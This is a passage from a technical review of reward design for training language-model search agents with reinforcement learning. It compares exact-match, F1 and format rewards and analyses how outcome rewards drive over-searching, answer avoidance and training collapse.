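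Other ways of recognising a correct answer also have problems. Song and colleagues tried rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for any answer that contained the reference, and it often wrote long answers with irrelevant material around the correct one. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains a search agent that handles images as well as text, compares an exact-match reward with one based on grading by GPT-4o, which can accept a correct answer in different words. Training with GPT-4o's grades raised average accuracy by 3.8 points, to 59.5%. However, the final test used the same grading prompt, so some of that gain may come from learning what this grader accepts.

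### Groups with nothing to compare

With an exact-match reward, a weak model often scores zero on every rollout in a group, and it learns nothing from those groups under GRPO. If each rollout has a 5% chance of being right, all the rollouts are wrong in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of groups of five, so only 14 or 15 questions in a batch of 64 would give the model any signal.

This calculation understates the problem because real questions vary in difficulty. Suppose the model gets one question in ten right half the time and never gets the others right. Its average success rate is still 0.05, but about 90% of groups are now all wrong. For a given average, uneven difficulty always raises the share of all-wrong groups, because (1 − p)⁵ is a convex function of the success rate p. The model then learns mainly from questions it can already answer some of the time.

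He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*. They used GRPO with groups of four to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about long conversations from retrieved excerpts. With an EM reward, no rollout earned any answer reward in several hundred steps. After they switched to F1, the average answer reward was 0.23 by step 5. The model's habit of answering in sentences probably contributed to the lack of EM reward. Asked which music service the user had been listening to, one F1-trained model correctly named Spotify, but in a full sentence, which would score 0 on EM. Even with the F1 reward, the best model gained only 1.2 and 1.4 points of F1 on the two test sets.

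Easy questions waste rollouts too. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to call software tools. Only about 20% of prompts produced rollouts with differing rewards, and for many of the others every rollout was right, even though they had filtered very easy and very hard prompts out of the smaller model's data.

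Training on a nearly impossible task can damage a model, even though a group of all-zero rewards should in theory leave it roughly unchanged. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run, not on search, in which the reward was right-or-wrong and the model almost never succeeded. Within 30 steps, its outputs lost nearly all their variety and shrank to about four tokens. The guide explains that short, safe outputs were the only ones the model could find that did not make matters worse.

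### Three rewards on a 0.8-billion-parameter model

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested whether EM holds back a small model. At Leiden University, they trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue and changed only the reward:

- EM alone, as in Search-R1.
- F1 alone.
- F1 with a format floor, which pays 0.1 for a wrong answer in correct format, as in ReSearch.

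The researchers ran each reward with three random seeds, which set the question order and the sampling of rollouts. All nine runs used groups of five, 64 questions per step, five passages per search, and a limit of ten turns and 8,192 tokens per rollout. Every ten steps they tested the model on 51,713 questions from the seven sets of the common test bed. The untrained model averaged 0.092 EM, even after work on the prompt had raised its score about elevenfold.

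Because the computing budget was limited, one seed ran to step 180, another to step 230 and the third to step 312. To compare the rewards fairly, Jayadas and colleagues used each run's best score from the first 180 steps.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM alone | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 alone | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with format floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

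All nine runs roughly tripled the untrained score, so the basic method works at this size. The exact-match (EM) reward came last with every seed, even on EM itself. It also came last on F1 and on a looser test that accepts any answer containing the reference.

The EM-trained models trailed mostly because more of their rollouts failed to finish. On the four multi-hop sets, 22.8% of their rollouts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 alone and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. The answers they did give were no worse. All three rewards did best on rollouts with two searches, and among the two-search rollouts that finished, EM training got 38.6% right, F1 alone 37.8% and F1 with the floor 34.1%. If finished rollouts were equally accurate under EM and F1, the difference in finishing would put F1 about 13% ahead in relative terms, close to its actual lead of 12.5% in the table. This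 check is rough because the failure rates cover only the multi-hop sets, and a model that fails to finish hard questions has its accuracy measured on easier ones.

The model had to learn to finish its rollouts. At the start of training, 72 to 75% of rollouts gave no valid answer, mostly because they ran into the token limit. By the end, the share that hit the limit had fallen to about 1% under both F1 rewards, but it was still 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% for the three EM seeds. Under EM, a wrong answer earns nothing, just like a rollout that runs out of tokens, so the reward favours finishing only when the answer is exactly right. In the longest EM run, the model shortened its rollouts midway through training and then lengthened them again.

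Jayadas and colleagues suspect that uninformative groups caused the EM deficit, but they could not test this because they did not record how rewards varied within groups. Their indirect evidence is that the EM runs had the smallest gradients (the raw signal for changing the weights) at every seed, and that over two of the three full runs the EM-trained model's choice of words stayed nearly as uncertain as at the start. Since none of the nine runs diverged, they think a weak signal explains the deficit better than instability does.

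Their training logs allow a rough estimate of how often groups were uninformative. Over the first ten steps, 4.5 to 4.8% of rollouts were exact matches, close to the 0.05 in the worked example, so nearly 80% of groups would have been all wrong under EM if all questions were equally hard. The average F1 reward was 0.072, about 0.025 more than exact matches alone would give. If a typical partial score was 0.4, about 11% of rollouts earned something, and about 56% of groups earned nothing. With the format floor, any valid answer earned something, so only about a fifth of groups would have earned nothing. These estimates are consistent with F1 beating EM by making more groups informative. However, the floor made far more groups informative than F1 alone and raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Groups whose rollouts differ only in format probably teach the model to finish but not to find the right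 answer.

Three seeds is a small sample. If the reward made no difference, the probability that EM would come last with all three seeds would be 1/27, or 0.037. Jayadas and colleagues had chosen in advance to test EM, but they had not registered a prediction that it would lose. The probability that EM would come either first every time or last every time is 0.074, and the probability that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 0.111.

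Training length matters too. Step 180 is a little over halfway through the training data, and several runs were still improving. When each run continued to its end, EM came last with two of the three seeds. With seed 44, it rose from 0.249 to 0.318 and overtook F1 with the floor, although F1 alone reached 0.352. EM may therefore just need longer training. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint on the same test questions they used to report its score, which inflates every figure. F1 alone beat EM by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, and they consider only the largest gap clearly bigger than this inflation. They tested one model, one training set and one group size, and larger groups might have helped EM as much as partial credit did.

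### When the F1-trained model stopped answering

Xu and colleagues found the opposite order on larger models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters with PPO on NQ and HotpotQA, using their short prompt that does not ask for reasoning. The table shows averages over the seven question sets.

| Model | Measured by | EM reward | F1 reward | F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
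| 7B | EM | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
| 7B | F1 | 0.496 | 0.471 | 0.525 |
| 3B | EM | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| 3B | F1 | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.400 |

At 7B, the model trained on F1 did worse than the one trained on EM, even when scored by F1. The F1-trained model's training score was stable at first and later dropped sharply. With each drop, the model answered fewer questions, while its accuracy on those it answered stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and saw the same pattern at 3B.

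They explain the F1-trained model's drift towards not answering by the equal reward for missing and wrong answers, which lets the model settle into the simpler behaviour. But EM also rewards the two equally, and the EM-trained model kept answering. Answering should bring more reward under F1, which also gives credit for partly right answers. The equal reward can explain why the score did not discourage the drift, but not why the drift began under F1 and not under EM.

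A model that has nearly stopped answering may be unable to start again, because it rarely produces an answer that training could reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that, under rewards that penalize wrong answers, the signal from the reward and the KL penalty's pull towards the original model both fall to zero when a model never answers. Plain F1 does not penalize wrong answers, so the result may help explain how Xu and colleagues' models got stuck but not how they reached that state.

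Xu and colleagues repaired the F1 reward by subtracting 0.1 if a rollout never searched and 0.1 if it gave no answer. The avoidance disappeared, and the repaired reward scored highest at both model sizes. At 7B it led EM by only 0.7 points, much less than the three-point gap between their run of Search-R1 and the published one. They did not try EM with the same penalties, so the gain could come from the penalties rather than from F1. With REINFORCE in place of PPO, the repaired reward scored 0.442 against EM's 0.425 at 7B, and 0.331 against 0.328 at 3B.

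The penalty for not searching may also protect against the reverse failure, in which a model answers without searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports this failure in a system of cooperating models trained on final answers. Between steps 300 and 400 of one run, the share of attempts without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and EM on a fixed set of questions fell from 26.0% to 21.8%.

### Why the two studies might disagree

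The Leiden and Xu studies rank the rewards differently, but in both, the model failed to answer most often under the lower-ranked reward, and the answers it did give were about as good as those from the other rewards. The 0.8B model did not learn to finish its rollouts with EM, while the larger models learned to answer and then stopped doing so during F1 training.

The difference in algorithm could explain some of this. PPO has no groups that cancel out when every answer is wrong, so the weakness that Jayadas and colleagues suspect in EM would hardly affect Xu and colleagues' models. Those models also started from a better position, which left partial credit less to fix. The untrained 7B agent got roughly 15% of NQ and HotpotQA questions right, so even under GRPO only about 44% of groups would be all wrong if every question were equally hard, against nearly 80% for the small model.

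Training length is another possible explanation. Xu and colleagues describe the first 250 steps of their F1 run as stable, and the main Leiden comparison stops at step 180. Longer runs fail more often. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) repeated Search-R1 training ten times, and one run had collapsed by step 200 and nine by step 1,000. But F1 training can also break down early. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), Wu, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and an F1 reward given only when the format was correct. The run collapsed at step 58 of 205, and its output became garbled. In the Leiden run with F1 alone and seed 43, accuracy on the test sets fell steeply between steps 130 and 190 before it recovered. The matched-horizon comparison does not show this fall because it uses each run's best checkpoint.

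Some of the F1 rewards also included a term that scored wrong answers differently from missing ones. The table shows what four rewards would give rollouts on the fragrance question, assuming every answer is correctly formatted.

| Rollout | EM | F1 | F1 with format floor | F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, answers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses "McComb, Mississippi" without searching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
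| Searches, answers "McComb" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Searches, answers "Houston" | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Searches, gives no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, 0.1 is enough. If four rollouts answer "Houston" and the fifth gives no answer, the fifth gets an advantage of −2 with either the floor or the penalties. If none of the five gives an answer, neither the floor nor the penalties help.

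Song and colleagues' comparison of rewards fits this account. Their F1 reward included a 2-point penalty for incorrect format, including a missing answer. With it, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 60.6% on three multi-hop sets by the containment rule, against 39.7% with an EM reward that gave 1 or −1. The gap was small on HotpotQA (65.4% against 62.0%), and almost all of it came from the other two sets, including 2WikiMultiHopQA (63.6% against 29.0%). This unevenness looks more like one run going wrong on certain questions than a general weakness of exact matching.

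The most plausible reading is that F1 is a good reward when something else keeps the model answering, but unreliable otherwise. The main difficulty, which Jayadas and colleagues point out, is that their 0.8B model kept answering even though it was trained on F1 alone. They leave open what makes a model stop answering. A test would need to train the same model with both algorithms, with and without a penalty for missing answers, well past step 250 and with several seeds.

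### Rewards for correct format

In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues measured the effect of adding a format reward to the exact-match (EM) reward. The combined reward is 1 − λ for a correct answer plus λ for correct format. Correct format requires every tag to be in the right order, no text outside the tags, and an answer at the end. They tried four values of λ and kept the best for each model size, which was 0.2 at 3B and 14B and 0.4 at 7B. The table gives average EM over the seven datasets.

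| Model | PPO, EM only | PPO, with format | GRPO, EM only | GRPO, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.312 | 0.382 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 0.325 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.350 | 0.420 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.491 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

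The format reward lowered accuracy in four of the twelve comparisons, although Jin and colleagues conclude that it consistently improves the final model. Accuracy fell for the 3B instruction-tuned model with GRPO, the 7B instruction-tuned model with both algorithms, and the 14B base model with PPO. These losses are between 1.5 and 2 points, small enough to be noise between runs. The gains of 7 to 9 points for the 3B base model and for the 7B base model with GRPO are too large to be noise. For the 3B base model with PPO, most of the gain came on multi-hop questions, with scores rising from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle and from 0.049 to 0.150 on MuSiQue.

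The way GRPO normalises rewards may explain why base models benefit most from the format reward. If all five rollouts keep to the format, each earns 1 or λ, and normalisation gives them the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0 would. The format reward therefore has an effect only while some rollouts still break the format. Base models break it more often early in training because they have not learned to follow instructions.

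A large format weight λ sped up learning but lowered the final score. At λ = 0.8, a wrong answer in the right format earns four times as much reward as a correct answer in the wrong format. Format rewards also make training curves misleading. In the Leiden runs with seed 44, F1 with the floor reached the highest training reward of the three because the floor rewards well-formed wrong answers. Its peak exact-match rate during training was the lowest, at 20.5% compared with 21.9% for F1 alone.

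Exact match is unsuitable for grading paragraph-length answers, so Jin and colleagues used F1 with a format reward instead. They trained on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and tested on both ASQA and ELI5, which asks for simple explanations. Their 7B model, trained with GRPO and a search tool, scored 0.504 on ASQA, compared with 0.437 for a model trained by reinforcement learning without search. On ELI5 it scored 0.275, slightly below the other model's 0.280. Word overlap is a weak measure of an explanation's quality, so the ELI5 scores are weak evidence of whether searching helped.

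### Rewards for finding the right passage

Jin and colleagues also tried to reward rollouts that found the right passage but misread it. They added 0.1 to the reward when the answer was wrong, the format was correct and the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. On top of the format reward, this intermediate retrieval reward changed average EM as follows:

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
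|---|---|---|
| 3B base, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B base, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B base, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B base, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The retrieval reward lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, and the loss of nearly five points for the 3B model with PPO is too large to confidently attribute to noise. For the 7B model with PPO, larger retrieval rewards lowered accuracy further. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already favours good queries, since they lead to correct answers, and that the string test may discourage searches the model would otherwise learn to make.

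Assigning the same credit to the whole rollout may also be a cause. If all five answers in a GRPO group are wrong and one rollout found the right passage, that rollout has an advantage of +2. The update then reinforces its wrong answer along with its good query. The string test is also crude, since a year or a common name can appear in an unrelated passage.

Wu and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and adjusted the penalties on individual searches. They treated a search in a losing rollout as probably sound if every passage it retrieved also appeared in a winning rollout for the same question. By that measure, GRPO penalised sound steps 43.97% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B. Their method reduces the penalty on a search in proportion to the share of its passages that also appeared in winning rollouts. It averaged 0.567 F1 over the seven sets, against 0.492 for plain GRPO, and did not collapse.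 They also rebalanced the advantages on final answers and stopped training the model on the opening thinking tag, so the adjusted penalties may account for only some of the gain. In the same comparison, four other methods that add signals for intermediate steps scored between 0.478 and 0.525, two of them below plain GRPO.

Penalizing poor searches can make a model search less. *IG-Search* (2026) describes a method that scores each search by the information it adds and gives negative scores a tenth of their usual weight. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B settled at about 1.85 searches per rollout. When negative scores counted in full, it drifted towards a single search and its accuracy fell.

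Some step-level rewards also take a lot of compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tests a reward that scores each step of a solution by having the model continue from that point several times. The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B on reasoning problems without a search tool. The continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated. Training with this reward beat plain GRPO when both had the same number of updates, but finished 14.3 points behind when both generated the same amount of text. Plain GRPO with double the initial learning rate came within half a point of the step-level reward's early gains.

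## When a model trained on outcomes chooses to search

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it favours searching on a question only if the model answers that question correctly more often with the search tool than without it. A short calculation shows how strong this preference is and when it disappears.

### The expected advantage of searching

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability p₀ when it relies on memory and with probability p₁ when it searches first, and that it searches in a share s of its rollouts. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward on that question is

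(1 − s)p₀ + sp₁

The advantage of a rollout is its reward less this average. A rollout that searches has an expected advantage of

p₁ − [(1 − s)p₀ + sp₁] = (1 − s)(p₁ − p₀)

and a rollout that answers from memory has an expected advantage of

p₀ − [(1 − s)p₀ + sp₁] = −s(p₁ − p₀)

GRPO changes the size of both figures but not their signs. In a group of five, each rollout's own reward makes up a fifth of its baseline, which shrinks the advantages by a fifth. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales them again.

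The table applies the formulas to three invented cases, for a model that currently searches 80% of the time.

| Case | p₀ | p₁ | Advantage of searching | Advantage of answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact | 0.05 | 0.55 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Well-known fact | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Search engine that returns random passages | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.02 | +0.08 |

Training makes searching more common on questions about obscure facts, such as the birthplace of a minor footballer. On well-known facts, such as the capital of France, rollouts earn the same reward on average whether they search or not, so these questions don't change the search rate. If searches return random passages, training makes searching rarer, because the passages add nothing and may mislead the model.

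How strongly training changes the model's tendency to search also depends on how often it already searches. In the simplest model of the choice, a single number sets the log-odds of searching, and the average update to that number is proportional to s(1 − s)(p₁ − p₀). The update is largest when the model searches half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never searches. If a model searches in 1% of its rollouts, a group of five rollouts includes a search only about 5% of the time, so training rarely provides evidence that searching helps. The reasoning model that Jin and colleagues trained in their follow-up to Search-R1 began in roughly this position. A model that searches 99% of the time rarely answers from memory, so training provides little evidence that a search was unnecessary.

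Because the same weights handle every question, a habit of searching learned on obscure facts can carry over to well-known ones, where the reward doesn't correct it. If the model could not tell in advance which answers it knew, its search rate would follow the average of p₁ − p₀ over the training questions. That average was clearly positive for Search-R1, since one retrieval step raised the untrained model's scores on both of Search-R1's training sets, NQ and HotpotQA.

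The same reasoning applies to each further search. Let p₀ now be the chance of being right if the model answers at once, and p₁ the chance if it searches one more time. After a search that found nothing useful, p₁ is probably higher. Once the passages contain the answer, the two are about equal, so the reward does not favor stopping.

### Training with four search engines

Jin and colleagues tested how the quality of the search engine affects these choices. They trained Qwen2.5-7B (the base model) with PPO four times, changing only the engine that searched the 2018 Wikipedia corpus:

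- Random noise returned randomly selected passages.
- BM25, an older method, ranked passages by the words they shared with the query.
- Approximate E5 used the dense retriever with a fast index that sometimes misses the closest passages.
- Exact E5 compared the query with every passage.

| Engine | Average recall | Average EM | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0.241 | Fell quickly until the model avoided searching |
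| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Rose gradually |
| Approximate E5 | 0.261 | 0.379 | Settled at a moderate number |
| Exact E5 | 0.304 | 0.430 | Settled at a moderate number |

The random-noise run behaved as the formula predicts for p₁ below p₀, and the model ended up answering from memory. Its score was close to the 0.276 that the same base model reached when trained without a search tool, and well above the 0.181 that Qwen2.5-7B scored without search before any reinforcement learning. A collapsed model also stops searching, but the score shows that this one had learned to answer without search.

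With BM25, the model searched more often than with E5, although each search was less useful. A weak engine like BM25 often misses on the first query, so a second query in different words still raises the chance of a correct answer. With E5, the first search succeeds more often, so a second one adds less. A poor search engine can therefore raise the search rate if its results are unreliable but sometimes useful, or lower it if they are worthless.

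BM25 trailed exact E5 by 14 points on NQ and PopQA but by only 3 points on HotpotQA and 1 point on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its recall was slightly higher. These two multi-hop sets draw on Wikipedia articles and name specific people and works, which suits a method that matches words. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the BM25 agent also beat the one trained with approximate E5 by 8 points. With one run per engine, the average gap of under 3 points between BM25 and approximate E5 could be due to chance, but the gap of nearly 19 points between random noise and exact E5 is too large for that.

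Jin and colleagues also tested the trained agents with different search engines. On Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 0.280 with BM25 and 0.424 with exact E5, the same score as the agent trained with exact E5. Averaged over three agents, the Bamboogle score was 0.277 with BM25, 0.429 with exact E5 and 0.528 with Google. The engine used at test time mattered much more than the one used in training, though Bamboogle is a very small set. The comparison left out the agent trained on random passages. That agent might well have kept answering from memory, since a model that never searches gets no evidence that the engine has improved.

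### An engine that returns nothing

Random passages are both useless and harmful, so the experiment cannot show whether a model stops searching when searching is merely useless. *Search-R1, Re-examined* (Su, 2026) separated the two by retraining Qwen2.5-3B using the Search-R1 method with two broken search engines, one that returned three random passages and one that returned no text. An empty result leaves p₁ roughly equal to p₀, so every training question resembles the well-known fact in the table.

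All three runs with random passages went from about 1.1 searches per question to zero within about 150 steps. With the empty engine, none of the runs learned to stop searching. Models trained on HotpotQA stayed near one search per question, about the same as with a working engine. The base model trained on NQ with PPO went from about 1.1 searches per question to about 3.2. The instruction-tuned model trained the same way reached 4.5 before the run collapsed. When trained with GRPO instead, it stayed at about one until that run also collapsed.

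Su had predicted that models would stop searching only when searching lowered the reward, because the reward does not include the cost of a search. The results support that prediction, but the formula does not explain why searching increased under PPO, since it predicts no change when p₁ equals p₀. Su attributes the increase to PPO's exploration. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic fails to recognise redundant searches as useless, which could also explain the increase. Neither explanation has been tested directly. An agent trained this way may keep sending paid queries to a search tool that has stopped working.

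### Measuring over-search

Over-search means searching when the model could answer unaided, or continuing to search after it has found enough evidence. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, call the first unnecessary search and the second redundant search, and they tracked both while training an agent with an outcome reward alone. By step 50, nearly every rollout included a search. Redundant searches rose throughout training to about half of all searches.

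Both trends follow from the outcome reward. Searching helps on enough questions to become the default, and by step 50 the model almost never tries answering from memory, which could show where searching is unnecessary. When the evidence is already in the context, another search does not change the expected reward, so redundant searches can accumulate.

Tang and colleagues then measured over-search in finished agents on the seven question sets. The table shows their results for an agent trained from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method. The third column is the share of questions answerable from memory on which the agent searched anyway.

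| Dataset | Searches per question | Unnecessary search | Redundant search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 1.24 | 97.9% | 24.1% |
| TriviaQA | 1.11 | 91.2% | 37.8% |
| PopQA | 1.26 | 94.2% | 12.6% |
| HotpotQA | 1.19 | 81.2% | 14.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.43 | 75.5% | 4.8% |
| MuSiQue | 1.38 | 75.0% | 12.7% |
| Bamboogle | 1.15 | 64.3% | 25.2% |
| Average | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |

The agent searched on more than four in five of the questions it could have answered from memory. This is the most direct evidence that it searches out of habit when the reward does not determine whether it searches. The untrained model answered 29.1% of questions correctly without searching, averaged over the seven sets and judged by GPT-4, so unnecessary searches affect a substantial minority of questions.

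The last column, the share of search steps counted as redundant, is harder to interpret. It is 37.8% on TriviaQA, where the agent averaged 1.11 searches per question. If the agent searched at least once on about nine questions in ten, follow-up searches made up less than a fifth of the total. The measure must then include some first searches that the agent did not need, so it is not directly comparable with the figure of one half from the training run.

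An agent trained by imitation was more selective about when to search. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7B model on rollouts selected by rejection sampling, which generates many attempts and keeps the good ones. The resulting agent searched unnecessarily on 52.5% of answerable questions, compared with 82.8% for the Search-R1 agent, although it made more searches overall (1.56 per question against 1.25). It also answered slightly more questions correctly, 45.7% against 42.9%. In this comparison, outcome-based reinforcement learning made searching less dependent on whether the model knew the answer, even though it led to fewer searches overall.

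Which searches are unnecessary also changes as the model learns. In Tang and colleagues' training run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. On those questions, p₀ had caught up with p₁ or come closer to it, so the incentive to search weakened just as the habit of searching had become established.

In Su's runs, the training questions affected how often models searched. Models trained on the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA searched more than models trained on NQ on every test set, by 0.13 to 0.30 searches per question. This was true even for the single-fact questions in PopQA, where the HotpotQA-trained models averaged 1.55 searches and the NQ-trained models averaged 1.34.

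Some models also adjusted how often they searched to the type of question. All eight 7B models searched more on multi-hop sets than on single-hop sets, by 0.62 to 0.87 searches per question. Five of the eight 3B models averaged one search per question, to within a few hundredths, on both. A multi-hop question can often be recognised from its wording, which is easier than recognising which simple questions can be answered from memory, so the 7B models' adjustment is not evidence that they could detect the limits of their memory.

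Over-searching wastes time and money, but its effect on accuracy varies. *KnowGPO* (2026), which introduces a method for giving credit to individual searches, gives an example in which an agent trained with plain GRPO reached the correct answer, searched for four more turns and replaced it with a wrong one. On the questions that only the KnowGPO agent solved, it averaged 9.83 turns and the GRPO agent averaged 11.55.

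A high search count alone does not show that the searches were wasted. Su found a case in which extra searches seemed to help. An instruction-tuned 3B model trained on HotpotQA with PPO averaged 3.98 searches and scored 0.403. When the prompt stated the maximum number of searches, the same recipe produced a model that averaged 1.80 searches and scored 0.329. For the corresponding pair of models trained on NQ, stating the maximum cut searches from 3.67 to 2.24 with no loss of accuracy.

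### Why searching rises in some studies and falls in others

Published training runs differ in whether an outcome reward makes a model search more or less over time. The table lists runs in which the only reward is a score for the final answer.

| Model | Algorithm and reward | Training questions | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base (Search-R1) | PPO, EM | NQ and HotpotQA | Rose |
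| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned (SAAS, first stage) | GRPO, F1 | NQ and HotpotQA | Rose to about 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base (Su) | GRPO, EM | NQ or HotpotQA | Stayed at about 1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Leiden) | GRPO, F1 | MuSiQue | Fell from 6.6 to 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Leiden) | GRPO, F1 with format floor | MuSiQue | Fell from 6.5 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Leiden) | GRPO, EM | MuSiQue | Fell, then rose again, from 6.5 to 6.2 overall |

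Much of the disagreement comes from where the models started. The Leiden model began with more than six searches per question, and 62 to 68% of its first rollouts ran into the token limit, so it had far more room to cut searches than to add them. Search-R1's base model began by writing too much filler. In the first 100 steps, Jin and colleagues saw its responses shorten sharply while the reward rose only slightly. Frequent searching and most of the gain in reward came afterwards. The F1-trained Leiden model and the first-stage SAAS model moved in opposite directions and ended only about one and a half searches apart.

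Limits on length push the search rate down, even though the reward does not depend directly on length. Jayadas and colleagues propose that the Leiden token limit acted as a hidden penalty on searching. A rollout that reaches the limit never gives an answer and scores zero, so another search can lower p₁ by using up the remaining space. In every run, the share of rollouts that hit the limit was strongly correlated with the share that had no valid answer (0.98 to 0.99). Under the two F1 rewards, training reward was higher when fewer rollouts hit the limit (correlations of −0.44 to −0.52). For EM, the correlation was −0.20 in the longest run, which fits the weaker pressure to finish under that reward, but it was −0.38 and −0.50 in the other two runs, so the pattern is not consistent.

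This evidence is correlational. Jayadas and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5 may have learned concise tool use before their experiment began, and they did not train a base model to check. Varying the token limit would test their explanation more directly. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints that searched more tended to score higher on the test questions, so searching less was not what made the model more accurate.

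A limit on actions works differently from a limit on tokens. Under Search-R1's limit of three searches, the count can rise only slightly. In Su's runs, PPO-trained models generally rose towards that limit during training, while GRPO-trained models levelled off below two searches. This is consistent with the difference between the algorithms that Xu and colleagues found. Some of Su's PPO models exceeded three searches by writing more than one query in a turn.

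*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) retrained Search-R1 from Qwen2.5-7B with a looser limit of 32 turns. The 45,000 training questions came in equal parts from NQ, HotpotQA and ASearcher, a collection of questions that need long chains of searches. The agent averaged 3.24 searches on HotpotQA and 5.77 on MuSiQue, compared with 1.19 and 1.38 for Tang and colleagues' Search-R1 agent, also 7B. The looser limit and harder training questions probably both contributed, but the two agents also started from different versions of the model, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

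Lee and colleagues' own method, SARL, increased searching further. After the model answers, it reviews its search record in a fresh context and judges whether it looked for everything the question required. If it decides it didn't, the training program returns the review to the model, which continues searching. The model reviews its searches this way only during training. By the end of training, it made more than six distinct queries per question. With GPT-4.1 judging the answers, it scored 0.614 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.484 for Search-R1.

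This increase can't be attributed to outcome rewards alone, because SARL also rewards the review. The model gets a bonus if a review ends with a correct answer and a large penalty if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and repeated reviews reduce the reward for the final answer. With the review but without these incentives, the model issued fewer than half as many distinct queries late in training, and its accuracy peaked and then fell sharply. The extra searching came from a reward that favoured finding missing evidence, which a reward for the final answer encourages only indirectly.

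The same experiments show that a falling search count can be a sign of collapse. Lee and colleagues trained two earlier agents, AutoRefine and ReSeek, which write comments on the retrieved text as they search. Both issued fewer distinct queries as training went on. AutoRefine ended with fewer than one search per question on all seven multi-hop and long-search test sets. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of very hard research questions, it averaged 0.01 searches and answered none correctly. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the fall in the probability of correct rollouts that Deng and colleagues described. ReSeek still averaged 16 searches on MuSiQue, which suggests it was repeating queries. Judged by search count alone, it would look more thorough than SARL, which averaged about 9 on the same set and answered far more questions correctly.

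A drop in the number of searches can be a bad sign even when it isn't a collapse. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), an agent trained with plain GRPO made sharply fewer tool calls as training went on, although its outcome reward rose. The paper interprets this as stopping too early, because the share of the necessary evidence that the agent found did not rise consistently. A version that also rewarded individual steps for finding evidence reduced its searches more gradually and found a steadily larger share of the evidence. Its outcome reward was only equal or slightly better, so outcome reward barely reflected the difference in how much evidence the agents found.

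## Rewarding a model for searching only when it needs to

An outcome reward does not penalize extra searches, so researchers who want fewer needless searches have to change the training signal. A small penalty for each search can discourage needless searches, but it can also discourage the ones a model needs. Most of the methods below are designed to avoid this.

### What a needless search costs

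In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) measured the costs and benefits of the web search built into four commercial models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The main test has 783 questions about facts that predate the models' training cutoffs, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Each model answered every question once without search and once with up to two searches allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each. GPT-5-mini made 844 searches and corrected 246 answers that it got wrong without search, at 3.4 cents per correction.

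A fact that predates the cutoff is not necessarily one the model can recall. Without search, GPT-5 got 24% of these questions wrong and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 59% wrong. Permission to search raised accuracy by 14 to 33 points. But accuracy was lower on the questions where a model searched more:

| Model | No search | One search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 85.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.3% | 85.7% | 65.2% |
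| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | 84.3% | 52.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 35.1% |

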